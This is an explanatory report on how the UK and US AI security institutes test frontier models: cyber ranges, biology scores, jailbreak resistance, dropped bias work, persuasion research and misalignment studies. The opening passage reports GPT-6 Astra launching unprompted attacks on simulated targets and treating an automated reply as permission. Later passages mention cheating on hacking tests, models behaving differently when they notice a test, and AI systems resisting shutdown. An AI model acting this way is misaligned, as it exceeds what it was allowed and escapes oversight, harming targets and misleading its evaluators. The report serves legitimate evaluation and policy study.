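As in July, the institute had switched off the cyber classifiers. It also rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions cannot explain all of the attacks.

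GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is useful when an attentive person supervises the agent, but many companies will not have such a supervisor, and asking does little to restrain an agent that treats a vague answer as consent.

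The institute considered simulation awareness the main limitation of the test. A model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently than it would in the real world. It might attack more freely if it concludes that nobody can get hurt, or less freely if it concludes that somebody is testing it. The institute said only that the model might attempt such an attack outside a simulation, and based this partly on earlier incidents.

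OpenAI's own tests were more favorable. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorized transactions, when browsing or doing office work. Both sets of results can be right, because OpenAI tested the model on ordinary jobs, while the institute gave it a hacking task without its usual filters.

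On 9 September, OpenAI made a similar point about its own evidence, adding to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

In ordinary use, OpenAI's standard safeguards should block the attacks the institute saw. The institute thought isolating and monitoring models might also be necessary, but warned that both could become less reliable as models improve. It believed it could greatly expand its method of turning past incidents into tests. But these tests mainly check for failures someone has already seen, and the institute called the search for new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question".

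## What has the UK institute found in cyber and biological testing?

In the UK institute's tests, AI models improved at hacking faster in 2026 than the institute had expected. By 2025 the best models answered hard biology and chemistry questions better than specialists with doctorates, but the evidence that they help novices succeed in a laboratory is weaker. Some companies' safeguards now take far more effort to defeat, though none had stopped the testers by the end of 2025.

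The institute kept hacking, biology and chemistry in its remit when it was renamed, so one would expect this part of its testing to have survived best.

### Measuring ability by the length of the task

Most of the institute's hacking tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must find a weakness in a small target system and use it to retrieve hidden text. Staff grade the puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them. The AI Security Institute reported that the best models succeeded on fewer than 9 percent of the apprentice-level puzzles in late 2023 and on about half two years later. No model could solve an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

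Scores like these become less useful as models approach 100 percent. The institute therefore also estimates a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains the calculation:

1. Staff assign each puzzle the time that a human expert would need. They timed people on more than a third of the puzzles and used experts' estimates for the others.
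2. Each model attempts the puzzles with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per puzzle.
3. From the success rates, staff estimate the length of puzzle that the model would solve 80 percent of the time.
4. They fit an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date, which gives the time the horizon takes to double.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would solve four out of five puzzles that take an expert 16 minutes, however long the model takes.

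In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time at 4.7 months. The horizon would grow about 2.8 times in a year at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second, so a 16-minute horizon would reach about 45 minutes or just over 90 minutes, respectively.

The two estimates seem to cover different periods. The chart in the December 2025 trends report, which also gives a doubling time of roughly eight months, starts in early 2023. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from leaving out the slower early years. In that case, progress still sped up, but around the end of 2024 rather than over the winter of 2025.

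Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. The institute could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because its puzzles were too short to give more than a minimum for the models' time horizons. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and the sixth too once staff removed the token limit.

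Without the limit, success rates were too high for staff to calculate a horizon. They kept it to compare new models with old ones, although it understates what the new ones can do. AISI reported in the summer of 2026 that raising such limits changes both a model's score and how fast the frontier appears to move. The software around the model also affects its score. In one 2025 experiment, two weeks of work on an agent's tools and instructions raised its score by nearly 10 percentage points.

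In July 2026 the institute also found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Cheating can inflate scores, so some errors may make the models look stronger than they are.

The trend is fairly robust. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from data on software tasks collected by METR, the nonprofit evaluator. METR uses different tasks, so the similar result makes it less likely that the trend depends on the institute's choice of puzzles. But both groups test many of the same companies' models, and the institute did not offer its curve as a forecast.

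### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

A capture-the-flag puzzle tests one skill at a time, but an attacker taking over a company's network has to chain dozens of steps across many machines. To test whether models can do this, the institute builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks without human help. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network and has 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute later tested Kimi K3 on it.

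In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not finish another range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary office computers, so the result shows little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

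Anthropic then gave the institute a newer version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

Six successes instead of three could easily be luck with so few attempts, but the success on Cooling Tower makes real improvement more likely. The institute concluded that a later version of a model can change estimates of what frontier models can do. A report written before release may therefore describe a weaker model than the one customers get, as with the early version of o1 in 2024.

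The Last Ones range has no defenders, and setting off an alarm there has no consequences. The institute therefore limited its conclusion, as it later did with Kimi K3, to small, weakly defended systems the model already has access to. It promised to build harder ranges.

### Zero Energy

The hardest of the new ranges, "Zero Energy", took five months to build, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company with sensitive commercial research, and has separate corporate, management and research networks and many of the protections a careful company would install. The builders planted no route to the target. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route either. The review is an example of the closer cooperation that came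 with the institute's new name.

The institute had expected no model released in 2026 to finish the range. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two had done so in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 12, with an unrelated fault stopping the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

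| Published | Model | Range | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
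| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in a row are much stronger evidence than three in ten. A model with a true success rate of 75 percent would succeed twelve times in a row only about 3 percent of the time (0.75¹²).

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which was released about two months earlier. The cost of a successful attack on this network therefore fell by about 60 percent between the two releases. The median is a better guide than the five hours given in some headlines, which was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. That run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

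The main flaw in the test was the range's misconfigured router. It let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without passwords, so they could skip breaking in from outside. The results therefore show what the models could do from inside a network but not whether they could get in. The mistake probably doesn't explain the jump between models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. The institute plans to fix the router and test models from both inside and outside the network.

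Help Net Security lists other limits of the test besides the disabled safeguards. One Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The range ran automated security software, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. It was small and had no cloud services or real users. Most companies' networks are different, but not necessarily harder to attack, because they also contain old and forgotten systems. Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy technology chief, thought the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones.

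The result may also understate the models' abilities. Better software around the models, a larger budget or a human guiding them could have helped. The institute saw both models do original security research, testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen on any of its earlier ranges. In a post quoted by The Jakarta Post, it wrote that readers should treat the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling".

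The institute has published no Zero Energy result for an Anthropic model. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* nevertheless concluded from the results that the Astra models are far better than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, which may well be true.

Haigh warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought the newest models could probably break into some British organizations on their own. He told organizations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to fix weaknesses in exposed systems within hours rather than days. The NCSC therefore responded to the finding at once, but only with nonbinding advice.

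According to Diario TI, institute staff tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released it in the middle of the month. Four days were enough for a full set of runs on the institute's hardest cyber range, because once staff have built a range, the tests run without them. Months of preparation therefore partly make up for short access, at least in hacking tests.

The institute told the models to attack in all these range tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes unprompted attacks, a separate problem that concerns alignment.

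### Biology and chemistry scores

The institute keeps its most sensitive biology and chemistry tasks secret, and most of the results it has published come from the trends report. That report covers models released up to October 2025, so it leaves out the newest ones.

The institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry, covering experimental design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 percent on the biology questions and 48 percent on the chemistry questions, which the institute deliberately made difficult. Models first beat the biologists in early 2024. By late 2025 the best model scored roughly 61 percent in biology, about 60 percent higher than the experts, and chemistry scores were catching up.

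Broad questions favor a model, because a person with a doctorate usually knows one part of a field well, while a model has been trained on some text about every part. Outscoring that person on 280 questions is therefore easier than outscoring a team of specialists.

The institute also tested experts and models on what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The experts scored 44 percent in biology and 38 percent in chemistry, and the best models scored almost 90 percent higher. By late 2025, every frontier model the institute tested outperformed the experts. In mid-2025, a model also beat the experts for the first time on questions that included photographs like those a beginner might take when stuck. These results are more worrying than the knowledge scores because such practical advice used to require an experienced colleague.

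Models did less well on tasks with many connected steps. When the institute asked them to design a piece of DNA for use in the laboratory, they could look up the parts but struggled to put them together correctly.

### Do the models help a novice?

The most direct evidence in the trends report comes from a study in which people without a scientific background wrote protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for a procedure with viruses. Some used a frontier model and others used only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. The report does not give the number of participants.

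The study found a real advantage for the group with a model, since even the low end of the interval is well above one, but the absolute size of that advantage depends on the internet group's success rate, which the institute left out. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would imply about 54 percent in the group with a model. If only 5 percent had succeeded, it would imply about 20 percent.

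The institute rated the feasibility of protocols on a ten-point scale, on which a score below five meant that the protocol lacked something essential. AI models did the scoring in the institute's own tests of protocols, and staff checked selected protocols in a real laboratory. Carrying out even a feasible protocol takes further skills, such as keeping samples free of contamination or noticing that something looks wrong.

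The institute reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. There is no published comparison with people who had no model. The correlation between use and success does not show that the model was the cause, because keen and careful people may both ask more questions and do better work.

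A randomized laboratory trial of 153 novices, published in February 2026, found no significant difference on its main measure between those who got help and those who didn't. Chance decided who got help, which deals with the problem of keen participants. The trial is therefore better evidence of what a beginner can do at a laboratory bench than anything the institute has published.

The trial does not rule out that models help. If it divided its participants into two equal groups, each had about 76 people, and a trial of that size will often miss a difference of less than 15 to 20 percentage points. It also almost certainly used models from 2025 or earlier, and the hacking results show how much can change in a year.

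The trial and the institute's protocol study are easy to reconcile if models help novices more with planning than with manual work. In that case, models would most help people who have laboratory skills but lack specialist knowledge, and a study of novices does not cover them. Models' expert-level scores in the institute's tests also make such help plausible, but they do not measure how much it would add to what these people could find in a library.

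### How hard the safeguards are to defeat

The institute measures safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. In the trends report, this took 10 minutes for one leading system and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later. Both figures are for requests about biological misuse. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

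This is progress, but two systems are too few to show a trend, and the institute found that simple attacks still worked on other systems of about the same age. Protection was usually weaker outside biology, even on the same model. More capable models were not noticeably safer either. In data from a public competition, a model's general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute attributed the differences mainly to how much effort each company put into its defenses.

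Hours of expert effort may also become a poor measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do more of the work, an attacker could need little skill or time to break a system that would still take a human expert hours.

The institute does not seem to have published a newer figure in hours. OpenAI's own tests suggest continued improvement in resisting hacking jailbreaks. *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's set of these jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that refusal rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would still succeed about 59 percent of the time, but OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky.

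All of this applies to closed models, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can strip out its safeguards and its developer cannot repair it afterwards. The institute has looked for protections that would survive this, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 it reported that such filtering worked well on open-weight models that predict protein properties and did little damage to their other abilities, but that further training might undo it. On the same day it published a test of whether coding agents can rebuild specialized biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting such a tool to approved researchers protects less than it seems to.

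The trends report therefore presents strong safeguards on the best closed models mainly as a way to give hospitals, companies and governments time to prepare before other models gain the same dangerous abilities. That time is getting shorter. In July 2026 the institute found that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

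GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so if that gap holds, an open-weight model as good at hacking would appear between January and April 2027. Haigh also expected open-weight models to reach that ability during 2027. The estimate is rough, since Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was still far behind the best American models on The Last Ones in July.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will use AI to defend against disease, starting with earlier detection of new biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports that the lab is part of a £165 million program, with the other £65 million going to surveillance and to countermeasures against priority pathogens.

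OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more, mostly as credits for using their models. They will also give the lab trusted access to models, and Google DeepMind will work with it on research. The cash value of this support is uncertain, because providing the credits costs the companies less than they would charge customers for the same use.

The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* gives the most detailed description of the lab, apparently in the government's own words. It describes an independent nonprofit that will work with the UK's public health, animal health and defense science agencies. The lab's listed tasks don't include testing commercial models. The description cites the UK institute only as an example of how to attract talented people and give them enough autonomy to work quickly, and it doesn't mention the lab and the institute exchanging staff or results.

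*UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) presents the lab as part of a strategy of setting up bodies outside existing departments to study and use AI. Another such body is the AI Economics Institute, which will analyze AI's effects on the economy. The AI Security Institute does not quite fit this pattern because it belongs to a government department. Being outside government should make it easier for the lab to accept help from companies, but it also gives ministers less direct control over how the lab uses that help.

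Cooperation between the two bodies would be useful, since the lab will learn which models are good at real biological work and the institute needs to know that to judge their dangers. Both will also depend on OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models. For now, the institute is still responsible for finding out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

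## What work on bias, fairness and social harms was dropped?

The UK institute stopped testing AI models for discrimination, and NIST removed fairness from what it asks of its research partners. The UK institute still studies other social harms, including how chatbots persuade people, how attached users become to them, and how criminals use them. Much less survived in the United States, where the government now uses "bias" mainly to mean political slant.

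### The American consortium

The American institute did much of its outside work through a research consortium that NIST set up in 2023 and that grew to more than 280 organizations. In March 2025, three months before the institute lost "safety" from its name, NIST issued a new version of the agreement that sets out the skills it expects of members. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a Wired story, reports that NIST deleted "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from those skills and added a request to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness." NIST also dropped the development of tools for labeling AI-made content and tracing the origin of content, which could help people spot faked images and recordings.

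Fairness and ideological bias call for different tests. To test for fairness, researchers might give a model two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and check whether it ranks them equally. To test for ideological bias, they might ask it about immigration and check whether the answers favor one party. NIST could have asked its partners to work on both problems, since a slanted chatbot with millions of users is also a reasonable concern. The US center has published one test for ideological bias, which checked mainly Chinese models for Chinese Communist Party narratives.

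On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and gave it six task groups. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges* traces the new name and scope to the AI Action Plan and sees them as part of a trend away from safety. Two of the groups still touch on social harm:

- One is building a tool kit for ARIA, NIST's program for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. ARIA therefore survived, though NIST did not specify whether the impacts include discrimination.
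- Another has "Bias Effects" in its name and works with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Its subjects are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. The goal is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence, so the group is probably more concerned with models misleading analysts than with models misleading the public.

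NIST also said it was "restarting" the consortium's group on chemical and biological security, which implies that the consortium's quiet period had interrupted this work as well as the work on social subjects. But NIST announced no group on fairness or on labeling AI-made content.

### NIST's risk framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. In July 2025 the Action Plan told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's notice above the online text still described the revision as "in progress" in August 2026, and no revised version seems to have come out since.

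The 2023 version therefore remains current, more than a year after the order to change it. It is hard to predict how much the revision will remove, because the instruction does not list bias or fairness by name. NIST could delete a few phrases, or it could read "diversity, equity, and inclusion" broadly and remove most of the framework's material on unequal treatment. Because the framework is voluntary, companies can keep using the 2023 version either way.

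### What the British team had done on bias

According to The Independent, Rishi Sunak promised when he founded the UK institute in 2023 that its work would range from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most serious dangers. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), the third progress report by the institute's chair, listed societal impacts as one of four areas of testing, alongside misuse, autonomous systems and safeguards. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, joined to lead the work on societal impacts. Hogarth had named Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in algorithmic bias, as a research director the previous October, but he now announced that Chowdhury would work with the institute in some other way.

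The AI Safety Institute (2024) described two studies of bias that it prepared around the Bletchley summit. In one, staff repeated an earlier experiment on image generators, using the same prompts on newer models. The pictures had improved, but the stereotypes persisted. In some cases, the prompt "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces.

The other study was the institute's own. Staff invented profiles of teenagers with different hobbies and school interests, and asked a language model to recommend a career, as a chatbot that had befriended the teenager might. They then changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 percent of the time and a historian 4 percent. With less affluent parents, it recommended diplomat 13 percent of the time and historian 74 percent.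 The institute probably chose a striking example, so this does not show how large the effect was on average. The design was still good because it tied bias to future earnings, which matter to the user.

The institute was already moving away from this work. In the same paper, it said it would focus particularly on psychological effects and on how AI affects what people believe. By October 2024, AISI described its research on societal impacts as studying whether AI can manipulate people's beliefs and whether the advice AI gives is safe.

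By the time Peter Kyle ruled out work on bias in February 2025, there was probably little left to stop, which partly supports the government's account of the change. Kyle wrote in *AI Security Institute* (2025), a statement to Parliament, that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work did not center on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". Hogarth likewise said in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that the focus had been on security from the start. Kyle's "always" is an overstatement, because a bias study was among the first examples of its work that the institute chose to show the public. The renaming also turned a shift in priorities into a rule, which makes it harder for staff to return to the subject if a new model turns out to be badly biased.

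### Crime and emotional reliance

Criminal misuse is the social harm that fits most easily under a security label, and a new team took it on. AISI described its first method in its May 2025 research agenda. Staff worked with other parts of government to write requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from an employer without alerting the auditors. They reworded and repeated the requests to make a large set, ran it on many models, and had another model grade each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. A high share of substantial answers means a model's refusal training is weak.

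The institute acknowledged that these tests used only text and single questions, and measured only whether a model complied. A real fraudster would ask follow-up questions and could use a cloned voice. Later work partly addressed these limits. AISI lists a partnership with the voice company ElevenLabs, announced in February 2026, and a method for measuring how much help models give in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. It has also published its approach to AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

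Research on emotional reliance is harder to describe as security work, but it continued too. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. One in 25 did so daily (Vallance, 2025, *One in three using AI for emotional support and conversation, UK says*). Use alone does not show dependence, since the first figure would include someone who once asked a chatbot for advice after an argument.

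The institute therefore also studied what happens when the chatbots stop working. Techworld BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* describes the institute's study of a Reddit community of more than two million users devoted to AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. During outages, users reported anxiety, depression, disturbed sleep and neglected responsibilities, and described these as symptoms of withdrawal. People who post during an outage are likely to be the most attached, so the study shows that dependence exists but not how common it is.

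### The persuasion study

The largest piece of surviving social research is a study the institute carried out with Oxford and other universities on whether AI persuades people better than expert humans do. Summerfield, whom the institute had hired to lead its work on societal impacts, supervised it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. The researchers first released their results in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey.

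In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The persuader was either a person or one of six AI models, and participants were not told which. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

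They made an effort to find strong human opponents and offered most of them prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid time to research them.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Humans' effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 paid online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
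| Elite debaters | 56, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 from a British fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points, and no individual human debater beat the models' average. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

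The AI models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held the models to human length and speed. The models normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limits, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across the groups in the study, the number of claims correlated closely with the amount of persuasion. But the limits also changed other things, such as how much time people had to think of objections, so the result does not prove that making fewer claims caused the drop in persuasion.

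The study found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's suspicion that their partner was lying was almost unrelated to the share of false claims, so they could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. A persuader using false facts might therefore do about as well as one using true ones. The institute still studies misinformation, then, but now under the heading "human influence".

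In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of about 15 pence is more reliable.

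In September 2026 the researchers asked 2,782 participants from the first three experiments about the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues found no lasting effect on donations. One chat is therefore unlikely to change many votes a year later, though it could matter in the last days of a campaign. Nobody yet knows what repeated conversations would do.

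The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers by text. A voter can end a conversation with a canvasser at the door, and a friend or a doctor may be more persuasive than any of the experts in the study.

### Who tests for discrimination now?

Critics of the British change objected to different things. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, was "deeply concerned" that bias had been dropped from the remit, as reported in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The fact-checking charity Full Fact complained that the change downgraded ethics, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025). The AI Now Institute, a research group, focused on the UK institute's partnership with defense scientists in its *AI Now Statement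 on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), and warned that the weaknesses of frontier models could themselves threaten national security.

The government responded that others were doing the work. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) cited his department's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funded projects to address bias, and its work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that AI systems are safe and responsible to use.

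Kyle wrote the letter on 24 February 2025, and the Fairness Innovation Challenge ended in March. His department, DSIT, put the challenge's funding at just over £465,000 for four projects (*The Fairness Innovation Challenge*, 2025), which is less than 1 percent of what the UK institute gets in a year.

The projects were good, and all four found some bias. In one, which resembled the institute's career study, researchers wrote CVs that were identical except for the names and asked language models to rank them 200 times for each of four jobs. One model favored women for a human resources job and men for a software engineering job. Another team found that a model for predicting cardiac arrest in hospital did worse for patients with short medical records.

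These results also support the government's case, because they show how much bias depends on the setting. The hospital problem came partly from that model's training data, and a general test of a frontier model would not have found it. Regulators who know hospitals or hiring may be better able to look for such faults than a central laboratory.

There are few regulators, and they mostly act on how organizations use AI. DSIT published statements from the two that supported the challenge. The Equality and Human Rights Commission planned to press for transparency about the use of AI and to challenge breaches of equality and human rights law. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, was working on automated decisions, among other subjects. Neither statement mentioned testing general-purpose models before release. If a widely used model ranks job applicants with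 some names lower, each employer that builds on it may repeat the fault, and rejected applicants will rarely know there is anything to report. One test before release could catch the problem for all those employers. The regulators do related work, but nobody in the British government seems to have taken over what the institute gave up.

In the United States, the civil rights criticism is mostly about secrecy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, who thinks the security framing overshadows civil rights, told the Associated Press that decisions about model safety "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". But NIST had cut fairness from the consortium's agreement a year and a half before the Super Intelligence Force existed, so secrecy did not end that work. Logan Koepke of Upturn asked what government testing is for when companies hire their own evaluators, and that question is harder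 to answer for work on bias. Companies have a commercial reason to pay for tests of hacking and control, since an escaped agent is a public disaster for them. They have less reason to pay outsiders to look for discrimination, which could expose them to lawsuits.

Another possible defense, which officials do not seem to have made openly, is that a body that avoids contested subjects may be easier for ministers to fund and protect. The growth in the British institute's funding and staff after 2025 fits this idea, though ministers may have been just as willing to fund an institute that kept a small team on bias. The persuasion study dealt with disputed political questions without causing the institute any obvious political trouble. In the United States, dropping fairness did not stop the White House from removing the center's director or halting its reports.

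## Did the security framing narrow testing from misalignment to misuse?

The security framing did not narrow testing to misuse in Britain. The UK institute has published much more on misalignment since it dropped "safety" from its name than before. The US center published mainly on misuse before its renaming, and nothing on misalignment. It has since published a little on misalignment, though less than on misuse, and nobody outside the government can count its unpublished work.

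### The argument

The fear was that misalignment would go the same way as the institute's work on bias. The argument has four steps:

1. Security means protection against an adversary, such as a thief or a hostile state.
2. Misalignment has no adversary, because nobody wanted the model to do harm.
3. A security body will therefore test what attackers can do with a model, or to it, and neglect what the model does unprompted.
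4. Both institutes became security bodies, so their testing will narrow to misuse.

Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published the day the British institute was renamed, argued that the security framing neglected faults in AI systems themselves. The advocacy group observed that the government's examples (biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse) all had a clear perpetrator. It compared this focus to ignoring the safety of an airplane and worrying only about who the pilot is. The group warned that a model running a power grid could fail disastrously without an attacker, and pointed out that AI systems had already deceived people strategically and resisted being shut down. It was fine with the American institute copying the new name, as long as that institute worked on both misuse and faults in the systems.

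Other critics of the British change had different concerns. The "significant narrowing of focus" that UKAuthority reported concerned bias and discrimination, and the AI Now Institute objected to closer ties with defense.

Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, denied that the work would change. His letter to the Commons science committee ten days later answered the argument better. In it, he cited the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, and wrote that risks might come not only from malicious people but "from the models themselves", and that the country must not ignore them. Such reassurances are easy for a minister to give, though, so it is worth checking what the institute then published.

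### Sorting the published work

AISI lists 97 posts from February 2024 to 26 October 2026. The American record is less complete, with 21 tests, research posts and guidance documents from 2024 to November 2026 across NIST's news items, the center's research blog and its separate assessments of Chinese models. The table classifies both sets by title and summary, and by content where the work is described in more detail.

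| Body and period | Misuse | Unprompted behavior and control | Attacks on AI systems | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, before February 2025 renaming | 5 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| UK, after renaming | 11 | 18 | 7 | 36 |
| US, before June 2025 renaming | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| US, after renaming | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Many cases were doubtful, and these rules decided them:

- Tests of whether a model can copy itself or escape from an isolated environment count as control. They measure ability, but the danger is mostly that the model would do it on its own.
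- Work on jailbreaks and safeguards counts as attacks on AI systems, although its purpose is usually to prevent misuse.
- A broad test of one model counts as misuse if it covered hacking or biology. All five American evaluations of Chinese models are therefore in that column, although two of them also tested hijacking.
- Persuasion, sycophancy (a model telling users what they want to hear) and whether chatbots admit to being AI count as "other". One could argue that the last two are unprompted behavior.
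- The British "other" column includes partnerships, grants and staff news, which the American count leaves out, so those two columns are not comparable. Joint tests count once for each country.

The share of the British institute's posts that dealt with unprompted behavior and control rose from 4 percent before the renaming to 25 percent after it. Counting the two most doubtful early posts, one on safety cases and one on the automation of AI research, would raise the earlier share to 12 percent, about half the later one. A stricter count, which includes only posts about what models did without instructions and leaves out control methods, grants and tests of ability, gives none before the renaming and seven after it. The institute also kept publishing on misuse, with 11 posts in the roughly 20 months after the renaming, compared with five in the year before.

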